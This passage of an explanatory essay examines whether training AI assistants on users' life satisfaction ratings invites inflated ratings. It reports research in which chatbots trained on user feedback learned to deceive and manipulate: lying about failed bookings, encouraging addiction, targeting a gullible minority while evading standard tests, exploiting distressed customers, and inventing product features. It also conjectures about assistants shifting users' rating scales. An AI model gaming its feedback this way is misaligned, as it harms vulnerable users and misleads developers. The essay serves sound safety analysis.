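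The susceptible group can be much smaller than that. If a tactic adds 2 points for 2% of users and nothing for anyone else, it raises the average by only 0.04 points. With 10,000 raw ratings per policy, that is 1.4 standard errors, so a developer who looks only at the overall average would probably miss the effect. But the susceptible 2% are 200 people under each policy, and a 2-point difference between two groups of 200 is ten standard errors. Training could pick up the effect if something in the conversations identified these users.

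People with strong emotion globalizing are one possible group, and the way they write about a bad day might be enough to identify them.

### Targeting a susceptible minority in simulations

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a model learns to find such groups through training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025). They mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, on feedback from simulated users.

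In each round of training, the chatbot talked with users played by another language model, which rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had earned a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had earned a thumbs-down. They updated the chatbot on both and started the next round. They used about 128,000 different opening situations, of four kinds:

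- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing, and liked being encouraged.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error message.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something risky. If they did, they had a good time and gave higher ratings afterwards.
- In political conversations, users liked the chatbot to agree with them.

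Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The chatbot learned to encourage addiction, to claim that failed bookings had gone through, to leave out the risks of what users were considering, and to agree with extreme political views. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about an addiction wants encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded encouragement, and others, who preferred sound advice. The chatbot could see a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

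The way developers select training examples can help a small group have this much influence. If they pool conversations from all users and train on the top-rated sixteenth, a group that makes up 2% of users and gives top ratings could supply almost a third of the positive examples.

#### How the chatbot recognised them

A profile that calls someone gullible is a very strong hint, so the researchers repeated the experiment with other clues and with half of the users gameable. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original profiles.

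In another version, both kinds of user began in exactly the same way, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. It evidently learned something about users from their responses, but it made many mistakes, including giving harmful encouragement to some users who wanted sound advice.

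These results matter for life satisfaction ratings because someone who has talked with an assistant for months has told it far more than a favourite colour. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

#### Why developers might not notice

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently than it had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

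Filtering out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, though, it replaced one form of manipulation with another. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather.

When the researchers also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. A company that had trained an assistant on life satisfaction might find this reasoning especially convincing.

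#### How far the simulations apply

Language models played all of the users, and the researchers decided in advance that some of them would reward harmful replies. The experiments therefore show that training can find a susceptible minority when one exists, but not how many real people would respond that way. The reward also came from feedback on conversations of one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the chatbot was hardly more harmful than before.

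A life satisfaction survey might discourage some of what the chatbot learned. Someone it had encouraged to gamble away their savings would probably rate their life lower a month later. Pleasant talk just before the survey does no such harm, so a delayed rating would do less to discourage it.

Williams and colleagues didn't train on feedback from real people because it would have been expensive and, in these settings, ethically difficult. They instead cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback could lead models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions.

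### Later evidence from real conversations and newer models

Research from 2026 suggests that some users are susceptible and that current models can use what those users reveal. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of being severely vulnerable, for example because of a crisis.

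One in 300 is well below the 2% in the simulations. But Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the targeting weakened as the gameable group shrank, and a large company would still have many such conversations to train on.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that the ones with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. This doesn't prove that the harmful elements caused the approval, since people who hand over their decisions to an assistant may be more appreciative. But a company that trained on those ratings would reinforce whatever the conversations had in common.

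Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether models exploit vulnerability when they have a reason to. They gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant in 540 everyday situations and told them to steer customers towards an option the model would not otherwise have recommended. In one case, an airline passenger short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. With no sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it used the passenger's lack of money as a reason to take it.

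Across 619,600 replies, 14 of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used a customer's distress or money problems to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies. To measure targeting, the researchers compared customers who mentioned a vulnerability with otherwise identical customers who said the opposite. Among the nine open models, the sales goal increased exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't. The models were no more likely to target customers with nobody to talk to, and slightly less likely to target those who said they knew little about the subject.

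These models were following instructions and had not learned the behaviour from a reward. But a model that can already use a person's distress to sell a voucher doesn't have to learn the tactic from scratch.

A model can attempt manipulation without succeeding, so experiments with real people are also important. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes several, on public policy, finance and health, with participants in the US, the UK and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. Jiang and colleagues cite research with 10,101 participants in which how often a model used such tactics did not reliably predict how much people changed.

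In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people took advice from a GPT-4o assistant that had a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the assistant as helpful.

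## Would an inflated rating fade?

The effect of one pleasant conversation on a life satisfaction rating would probably fade within days or weeks, but a company might never see it fade. If its assistant talks with users shortly before every survey, each rating is raised again and the gain looks permanent. Some kinds of inflation might also last without further conversations, for instance if the assistant changes what a user means by an 8, but there is little direct evidence about them.

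### A simple model of fading

Suppose a conversation raises Mira's rating by 0.3 points, which is the top of the range from the mood experiments, and half of whatever remains disappears each day. After t days,

remaining lift = 0.3 × (1/2)^t

That leaves 0.15 points after one day, 0.04 after three days and about 0.002 after a week. The slowly changing component of a rating fades in the same way, but over years. The table shows how much the result depends on the half-life, the time for half of the lift to disappear.

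| Half-life | One day later | One week later | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hours | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One day | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.00 |
| One week | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Four weeks | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly such a lift fades, but moods probably wear off fast. If mood's fading influence explains the whole drop in Anić and Tončić's correlations, from 0.51 to 0.06 in about three and a half hours, its half-life is a little over an hour. A judgment of life as a whole may not change so quickly, and a conversation can do more than change a mood. The six-week retest in Germany suggested that some influences on the ratings last for weeks.

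### Two to three weeks after one conversation

The closest thing to a direct measurement is a UK AI Security Institute study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,302 UK adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine randomly assigned groups discussed their health, career or relationships and got advice, while the ninth talked about hobbies. Everyone answered the same questionnaires before the conversation, just after it, and two to three weeks later. The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep and general wellbeing, into a single score, so life satisfaction was at most a small part of it.

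Wellbeing rose after people talked to a chatbot about hobbies, but by the follow-up it had fallen roughly back to where it started. Some of the rise may have had nothing to do with the chatbot, since everyone in the trial talked to one.

Just after the conversation, people who received advice scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). Such scores usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so this is a small effect. Two to three weeks later the gap was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

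If the gap shrank steadily from 0.09 to 0.02, its half-life was about eight days. But the true gap at the follow-up could have been zero, in which case the effect might have vanished within hours. It could also have been as large as 0.07, which would imply a half-life of nearly seven weeks. A single follow-up can show that an effect has probably faded, but not how fast.

The gap just after the conversation still matters for training. If life satisfaction ratings behaved like the combined score, a company that collected them at the end of each conversation would reward its assistant for chatting about hobbies instead of helping with problems, even though ratings would show no difference between the two kinds of conversation a few weeks later.

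Three quarters of the people in the advice groups said at the follow-up that they had followed the advice. Their wellbeing had risen by 0.11 more than that of people who hadn't. But they were already 0.05 ahead just after the conversation, before they could have acted on much of the advice. People who followed suggestions about their hobbies had a similar advantage. Some of the difference is therefore probably due to the kind of person who follows advice, or who says they did.

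At the follow-up, wellbeing was 0.05 higher when the researchers had given GPT-4o personal details about the user than when they hadn't. Even these users did no better than the hobby group, so Luettgau and colleagues think the personal details offset the negative effect of discussing a problem but added no further benefit.

### When every rating follows a conversation

Suppose a company asks Mira for a rating every Sunday evening, and she would answer 7.0 on average without the assistant. The assistant talks with her just before each survey, which raises her rating by 0.3 points, and this lift halves each day. Her recorded ratings average 7.3 from the first Sunday onwards. She would average 7.15 on Monday evening and about 7.03 by the middle of the week, but the company asks only on Sundays. Averaged over the week, the lift is 0.06 points, a fifth of what the company records.

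A chart of Mira's ratings would show a step up followed by a flat line, because each conversation restores the lift that has faded since the last one. If she skipped the conversation one Sunday but still answered the survey, her rating would average 7.002. The fading is visible only in ratings that people give without a recent conversation, so a company that always asks at the end of a conversation would not detect it.

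The average across all users could be even more misleading. If people start using the assistant at different times, the average rises gradually as more of them start, much as it would if their lives were slowly improving.

In principle, the lifts could also add up. If each lift had a half-life of one week and each weekly conversation added 0.3 points, the total would approach 0.6 points over many weeks. But people may respond less to the same treatment each time.

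#### Does repetition weaken the lift?

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions were warm and encouraged friendship with the user, while others were cool and formal. Participants rated their mood before and after each conversation.

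The warm versions left people feeling more positive than the cool ones did, by an average of 2.5 points out of 100. But the warm versions' effect on mood shrank by about 0.12 points per session, or 2.3 points over 20 sessions. People also found the warm versions more engaging, by 11 points out of 100 at first but only 4 by the twentieth conversation.

If lifts in life satisfaction weakened like this, they would fade somewhat even with a conversation before every survey. A lift that shrank by 5% a week would fall from 0.3 points to 0.08 in half a year. However, Kirk and colleagues kept each version of the chatbot the same throughout the trial. A company that kept training its assistant would favour any new approach that still raised ratings, which might keep the lift from shrinking, though this is conjecture because nobody has tried it.

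In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants reported less loneliness after each day's session with a chatbot than before it. The drop on all seven days suggests that the benefit partly faded between sessions and returned with the next one.

### After a month of daily conversations

In the largest trial so far, people enjoyed a month of conversations with AI, but their life satisfaction fell. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice, while the other half carried on as usual. They report the results in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a working paper from the economics research network CESifo.

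*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a report in Fortune, describes a study of 12,365 people. The group assigned to daily conversations rated its AI conversations as enjoyable, and as more pleasant on average than the control group did. After 28 days, though, its members were less satisfied with life than the control group, felt lonelier and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone.

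The study measured life satisfaction with a single question answered from 0 to 10, as a company might. Its registered plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), calculates that 8,000 people completing both surveys would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, or about 0.12 points if the standard deviation is 2. The decline could therefore be statistically clear and still small.

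Anyone who followed the instructions would have talked with an AI within about a day of the final survey. If those conversations raised their ratings, the increase was too small or too brief to offset the month's other effects.

Before the trial, Fréget and colleagues proposed that daily conversations might either help people work through their feelings or encourage them to brood, and might either make it easier to be with others or replace other people. The results fit the negative prediction in each pair, and Fréget told Fortune that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination. But the researchers never saw the conversations, so they couldn't check this directly. They also planned no survey after the 28 days, so it is unclear how long the decline lasted.

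Other trials have found a similar gap between how people feel in the moment and how they are doing weeks later. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions were no better than the cool ones for people's emotional or social health over the month. People who talked about emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health at the end (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with first-year university students in which a chatbot seemed to ease negative mood but, unlike texting with another student, didn't reduce loneliness.

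#### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, with 981 people, but it is less informative about inflated ratings because life satisfaction was not one of its four main outcomes. Those were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice versions of ChatGPT, and to personal, non-personal or free conversation. Everyone was supposed to use it for at least five minutes a day.

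In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that loneliness and socialising both fell slightly on average over the four weeks. They noted that the season or the holidays could explain both changes, because every participant used a chatbot. They also reported some advantages for voice over text, but in the revised version they found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

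People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes on all four measures. Heavy use may have done harm, or lonelier people may have used it more. The trial ended with the last week of use, so it can't show whether any effect faded afterwards.

#### What changes when life satisfaction is the reward

Nobody had trained the assistants in these trials to raise life satisfaction. The trials are good evidence that enjoying a chatbot doesn't automatically make people more satisfied with their lives, but they can't show how far ratings would rise if developers reinforced whatever raised them.

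Training on life satisfaction would discourage whatever lowered the French participants' ratings, if the decline showed up in the data. But inflating ratings again before each survey could hide the decline. Suppose daily conversations lower Mira's satisfaction by 0.1 points because she sees less of her friends, while a cheerful talk just before each survey adds 0.3. The company records a gain of 0.2 points and rewards the assistant, although Mira's life has become slightly worse.

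### Inflation that could last

An assistant could inflate a rating by briefly lifting a person's mood. It might also influence how the person answers in ways that last after the mood has passed.

#### Remembering an earlier answer

If Mira answers 8 after a cheerful conversation, she might remember the 8 a month later and give it again. This is conjecture, since no study seems to have tested whether inflated life satisfaction ratings persist this way.

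Remembering earlier answers would change how the lift fades. Suppose Mira's answer is half a fresh judgment and half a memory of her previous answer. If she had no further contact with the assistant after an inflated rating, the lift would halve at each survey, from 0.3 points to 0.15 and then 0.075. With monthly surveys, the lift would take months to fade, even if her mood had returned to normal the same evening.

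Remembering earlier answers wouldn't make the long-run inflation any larger. If a conversation before each survey raises Mira's fresh judgment by 0.3 points, and the answer she remembers was also 0.3 too high, a rating that mixes the two is still 0.3 too high. Her ratings would take longer to rise when the conversations began and longer to fall when they stopped.

Retests suggest that people don't rely heavily on memory. If most people repeated what they remembered, ratings an hour apart should agree much better than ratings two weeks apart, but in the studies of single questions by Lucas and by Krueger and Schkade, they agreed hardly any better. Memory could still be part of the practice effect in the German panel.

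Repeated questions can also change the average answer. In the week-long loneliness experiment, loneliness fell in the comparison group too, and *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* attributes this to questioning the same people repeatedly. The experiment doesn't show whether participants remembered their earlier answers.

A company could unintentionally make memory much more important. If an app displayed last month's rating next to the question, every user would have an earlier answer to be consistent with. An assistant with access to the ratings could have the same effect by mentioning that the user had recently rated their life an 8.

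#### Changing what the numbers mean

People can also change how they use the scale. Suppose Mira's satisfaction is 70 on a fixed scale from 0 to 100. If a 10 on the survey means 100 to her, a perfect life, she answers 7. If the assistant persuades her that nobody's life is perfect and a 10 should mean 90, her rating becomes 70/90 × 10, or about 7.8, which she rounds to 8 even though she is no more satisfied than before.

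Fabian (2023), in *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction scale data*, calls this scale norming, meaning that people answer the same survey question on qualitatively different scales in different rounds. A 7 this year may then mean a different level of satisfaction than a 7 last year. Health researchers study a broader set of changes, including changes in what people value, under the name "response shift".

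In *Adaptation or Scale-Norming?*, Fabian argues that when ratings recover after a shock, people may have changed how they use the scale instead of regaining their satisfaction. He distinguishes this scale norming from adaptation, in which people get used to a change and their satisfaction does return to its earlier level. The two are hard to separate in survey data.

To look for scale norming, Fabian (2021), in *Measuring Scale Norming in Longitudinal Life Satisfaction Reporting*, proposed asking people to describe what each point on the scale means to them, then showing them their own descriptions in later rounds. If Mira had once written that an 8 meant having time for her friends and no money worries, she could check whether that described her life when she next gave an 8. This was a proposal for research and doesn't show how common scale norming is.

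No experiment has shown that a chatbot can cause lasting scale norming. It is plausible, because conversations about how lucky someone is, or what they can reasonably expect from life, are partly about what counts as a good life. A user who had accepted a more generous standard might keep using it without any reminder. Their ratings would then still be inflated weeks after the last conversation, so a later survey wouldn't expose the inflation by showing a decline.

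The scale could also shift the other way. Someone whose life has improved might decide that a 10 requires more than she used to think, and her rating would then understate the improvement. Training an assistant on ratings would discourage it from raising people's standards, even if higher standards were good for them.

#### When contact becomes part of ordinary life

Suppose someone talks with an assistant every evening, each conversation brings the lift back up to 0.3 points, and the lift has a half-life of one day. For as long as the habit continued, the lift would never drop below 0.15 points, and a survey at a random time would find a lift of about 0.22 points on average.

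Whether this is inflation depends on what the habit does for the person. A daily conversation that someone enjoys is a real part of their life, like a daily walk. But a rating can also stay high because the user is always in a mood that the assistant has just improved, while the rest of their life stays the same or gets worse.

If regular use of an AI assistant were inflating people's ratings, the ratings should fall when they stop using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested something close to this with 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US. They blocked a random half from using AI assistants for two weeks and the other half for one day. The longer break had no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing, but it reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and people in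 this group met more people in person.

So there was no sign that regular use had been raising these people's wellbeing. But 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and a tool for drafting emails has less influence on someone's mood than a companion they confide in every night. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out those most attached to it.

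The trial also suggests that the effects of a break from AI can outlast the break. Two weeks after it ended, the group that had stopped for longer was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Its members said they were using AI less than the control group, although the usage records some of them shared showed no clear difference. The reduction in loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but not among those who used it for more time each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI may become part of people's routines over the years, so giving it up changes more of their lives.

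People may also keep using an assistant after it has stopped doing much for their mood. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points out of 100 each week, even as the warm versions became less enjoyable. About 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time but became more distressed about parting from it. When people like this stop using an assistant, their life satisfaction ratings might drop below where they started and then recover, but no trial has measured this yet.

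## Does fading show that a gain was false?

A gain in life satisfaction can be real and still fade. For example, people's ratings rise around the time they marry and fall almost back to where they started within a few years, apparently even among couples who are still together. So if users' ratings rise after they start talking to an AI assistant and then fall back, the fall doesn't show whether the assistant helped them or only inflated their answers.

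### Ratings before and after major life events

*Life events and personality trait change* (Haehner, Krämer and colleagues, 2025) combined seven long-running surveys from Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, with 196,256 participants. It compared each person's life satisfaction around the time of an event with their life satisfaction at other times, adjusting for the usual changes with age. This removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as a tendency for contented people to marry.

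The table converts their results to points on a 0–10 scale, assuming a standard deviation of 2. A dash means they found no statistically clear difference from the person's usual level.

| Event | One year before | One year after | Two years after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Birth of a child | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.16 | – |
| New job | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
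| Unemployment | −0.16 | −0.30 | −0.16 | – |
| Separation | – | −0.52 | −0.28 | – |
| Divorce | −0.50 | – | – | 0.04 |
| Death of a partner | −0.44 | −0.94 | −0.52 | – |

Most of the rise in life satisfaction around a wedding comes before it, presumably because the relationship matters more than the ceremony. Retirement made no clear difference at any point.

Some of this fading could mean that people's circumstances changed back, since someone who loses a job may find another, and some marriages end. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, by Clark, Diener and colleagues, uses twenty years of German data and avoids this problem by counting people as married for five years or more only if they were married at each of the last five interviews. It treats unemployment the same way. Even so, Clark and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that people adapt completely to marriage, and the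 same held for divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child and being laid off. Unemployment was the exception, at least for men, who hardly adapted to it.

Failing to find a lasting effect doesn't prove there is none. For example, the study included only 123 men whose wives had died, so it could easily have missed a modest lasting drop. But most of the gain in ratings after marriage had faded even though the marriages in the data were real and ongoing.

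Averages also hide a lot of variation. In *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, Lucas, Clark and colleagues followed more than 24,000 people for 15 years. After a change in marital status, ratings moved back towards their earlier level on average, but how far they moved differed substantially from person to person.

#### Some gains last

Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing*, studied 18 events in an Australian survey. People who had a large financial gain, such as an inheritance or a lottery win, remained more satisfied with their lives when the period studied ended three to four years later. People who had retired did too, though this conflicts with the seven surveys, which showed no clear change after retirement.

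By contrast, improvements in mood after every kind of positive event had disappeared within two years, and marriage raised life satisfaction without improving mood overall. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012), which pooled 188 publications, also found that mood and life satisfaction follow different courses after some events. A company therefore couldn't dismiss a gain in life satisfaction as false just because its users were no more cheerful.

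#### What these comparisons can't show

People aren't randomly assigned to marry or lose their jobs. *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being* compared people who had lost a job with similar people who hadn't. Those who had lost a job were less satisfied, but their ratings changed no differently from year to year than the others' did, so the job loss may not have caused the gap.

Events also tend to come in sequence, as when a couple meet, move in together, marry and have a child. Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues found in *Life events and life satisfaction* that the estimated effect of each step depends somewhat on which other steps researchers adjust for. When they adjusted only for earlier events, all four steps still raised life satisfaction.

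Even if every estimate is right, major events explain very little of how people's ratings change. In Haehner and colleagues' analysis, the timing of an event explained an average of 0.17% of the variation in a person's life satisfaction over time, partly because such events are rare. The effects also faded faster than the slowly changing part of a rating, which loses only about 11% a year in the German panel. The drop after a partner's death, for example, shrank by 45% between the first year and the second. Most of the slowly changing part must therefore come from something else, such as health or money.

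### Programmes designed to raise wellbeing

An assistant could easily suggest the exercises that psychologists have designed to make people happier, such as writing and delivering a letter of thanks or noting down three things that went well each day. Psychologists call these exercises positive psychology interventions. In an influential 2009 meta-analysis, Sin and Lyubomirsky put the interventions' effect on wellbeing at d = 0.61. That would be about 1.2 points, more than the effect of any event in the table.

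*Meta-analyses of positive psychology interventions* (White, Uttl and Holder, 2019) found that this was far too high. The original average gave every study equal weight, although many were tiny. A mindfulness study of 13 people found a correlation of 0.69 between taking part and wellbeing, while a study of an optimism exercise with 212 people found 0.03. As with the early mood experiments, journals had favoured striking results, so the small studies tended to overstate the effect. After White and colleagues corrected for this, the overall correlation fell from 0.29 to about 0.10, which corresponds to d = 0.2, or 0.4 points.

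Newer evidence is consistent with an even smaller effect. *Positive changes in daily life*, a meta-analysis of exercises people do during their day, reports a gain in wellbeing of 0.10 standard deviations (0.2 points) just after the programme and 0.21 (0.4 points) at a later follow-up. Neither figure is reliably different from zero, and the first is based on nine studies and the second on only five, so the true gain could have faded, lasted or grown.

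Few studies run long enough to settle whether fading shows that a gain was false. Akhter, Kumar and Shaheen (2026), in *Mapping the evidence base of positive psychology interventions*, note that follow-ups rarely lasted more than three months in an earlier synthesis of 39 trials. They also write that the benefits of a gratitude letter usually fade within weeks unless people make a habit of the practice.

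These programmes are also an imperfect example of honest improvement because participants, like the twins who did kindness and gratitude tasks, usually know that the exercises are supposed to make them happier. *Application of Positive Psychology in Digital Interventions*, a meta-analysis of programmes for children and young adults, found that the programmes had an effect of 0.53 standard deviations on measures of participants' mindset when the comparison group was on a waiting list, but only 0.09 when it did some other digital activity. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore come from being in a programme at all, so some of the 0.4 points could be inflation.

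### Why inflation can pay as well as real help

Whatever keeps life satisfaction stable also limits real improvement. Ratings rise by about 0.16 points, on average, between the year before someone starts a new job and the year after. A mood lift of about 0.2 points is small relative to the whole scale, but it is comparable to that gain. An assistant that cheered a user up before the survey might therefore earn more reward than one that spent months helping the user find a new job.

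The difference is even larger for the average rating, because nearly all users can have a pleasant chat, but only some need a new job or would do a wellbeing programme. The shares of users in this table are invented.

| What the assistant does | Gain per user affected | Users affected | Rise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people find new jobs | 0.16 | 5% | 0.01 |
| Gets people to complete a wellbeing programme | 0.4 | 20% | 0.08 |
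| Talks cheerfully just before the survey | 0.2 | 100% | 0.20 |

Real help should last longer and so earn more reward over time, but only if the company measures how people feel throughout the month. Kettlewell and colleagues do something similar when they compare life events, adding up each event's effect over the whole period instead of looking at a single moment.

Suppose a new job makes someone 0.16 points more satisfied for a year, while a cheerful talk before each monthly survey adds 0.2 points, a gain that halves each day. Over the year, the job adds about 17 times as much satisfaction as the talks. But the twelve surveys record an average gain of 0.16 points for the job and 0.2 for the talks, so the talks earn more reward.

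Training could still sometimes reward real help more than inflated reports. Some users have problems that an assistant could help solve, with a much larger benefit than the average new job brings, and the assistant could learn in training to find them. But the stability of reports gives no reason to expect training to favour this help, because it keeps the rewards for both helping and inflating small.

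### Four ways a rating can rise

A gain can be real or false, and it can fade or last. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | The gain fades | The gain lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Real | The assistant helps Mira make up with her sister. She is delighted for a few weeks, then gets used to it. | The assistant persuades Mira to see a doctor about her back pain, and the treatment works. |
| False | A cheerful talk before the survey makes Mira answer 8 instead of 7. By the next day she would answer 7 again. | The assistant convinces Mira that nobody's life is perfect. She now calls an 8 what she used to call a 7. |

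Repeated ratings can distinguish the cheerful talk from the back treatment, because only the gain from the talk disappears. They can't show whether a lasting gain came from the treatment or from Mira's new idea of what an 8 means. If Mira got used to the reconciliation quickly, her ratings would look much like those after a cheerful talk that took a while to wear off.

Circumstances rarely improve and then revert overnight, so a gain that has gone by the next day is probably an effect of mood. An improvement in circumstances can also take time to appear, since a twenty-minute conversation can't cure a bad back but can lead to an appointment. If Mira's rating doesn't move at first but rises three weeks later, without further contact, the most likely explanation is something that happened in her life.

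These time courses are only clues, because settling a worry can bring real relief within minutes, and a new standard for judging one's life might take weeks to take effect. Mira's rating can also fall while a real improvement persists, if she comes to expect more from life and uses the scale more strictly. To distinguish cases with the same time course, researchers need information from outside the ratings, such as whether Mira is sleeping better or her earlier written description of an 8.

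### A test by time course

Suppose a company has trained a new version of its assistant on life satisfaction ratings and wants to know how long the gain lasts. It could randomly assign users to the new version or the old one and ask everyone for a rating before they start. After a month of normal use, it would ask again right after a final conversation, then one day, one week and one month later.

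Nobody would talk to either version during that last month, since another conversation could restore a lift that had faded. People might miss the assistant, but if both groups missed it equally, this wouldn't affect the difference between them. Comparing two versions, rather than users with people on a waiting list, also gives both groups similar expectations.

Here is how a difference of 0.2 points would develop under five explanations.

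| Explanation | Just after | One day | One week | One month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheerful talk, with half the lift gone each day | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Good news that people get used to, with half the gain gone each week | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| A more generous idea of what an 8 means | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A treatment that has already worked | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
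| A treatment that starts to work in the third week | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

To make the results easier to interpret, the company should fix the survey dates in advance and send the questions itself. A random part of each group should skip the rating just after the conversation, in case people remember an inflated answer and repeat it the next day. The company should also check whether equal numbers in each group are still answering after a month, since dropouts alone could change the averages.

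#### How many users the test needs

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Those two standards give the formula

users per group = 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation / difference)²

For a difference of 0.2 points and a standard deviation of 2, this comes to 2 × 7.85 × 100, or 1,570 users per group. Adjusting for the rating people gave before they started can reduce this number, because it predicts part of their later rating. If the two ratings correlate at 0.67, the adjustment leaves 1 − 0.67² = 0.55 of the original variance, and 865 users per group are enough.

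| Difference to detect | Without the earlier rating | With the earlier rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 1,570 | 865 |
| 0.1 points | 6,280 | 3,460 |

Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people. Answers to a single question often correlate at closer to 0.6 over a few weeks, which would raise the 865 to about 1,000. These are the numbers of people who must complete the test, so the company would have to recruit more.

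Showing that a gain has faded takes more users than showing that it existed. With 865 users per group, the margin of error after a month would be about ±0.14 points. If the measured difference were then zero, the gain could have disappeared completely or could still be two thirds of its original size.

The company could instead test the change in each user's rating between the final conversation and the last survey. If those two ratings also correlate at 0.67, it would need about 1,040 users per group to detect a drop from 0.2 points to zero, and about 4,150 to detect a drop from 0.2 to 0.1. A company with millions of users could easily recruit that many, but it would have more trouble persuading them to give up the assistant for a month.

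### Training on a later judgment

If ratings given right after a conversation are so easy to inflate, a company might train its assistant on later ratings instead. In *RLHS*, the closest experiment, which concerned shopping advice, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on judgments made after the outcome of the advice was known. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

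In their main task, a shopper wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose one of three products or buy nothing. The chatbot could see every product's features and price, but the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model played the shopper. It talked with the chatbot, made a decision and judged which conversation in a pair had served it better. In the standard version of training, it made these judgments right after deciding, while in the hindsight version it first learned how the purchase had turned out.

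Liang and colleagues also scored the actual benefit to the shopper. A product without the required feature scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the lowest available.

When the chatbot was trained on immediate judgments, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose steadily while the benefit to them fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When it was trained on judgments made in hindsight, satisfaction and benefit rose together, and the chatbot admitted when no product was suitable.

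The researchers then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people recruited online, who rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought the product found out afterward whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
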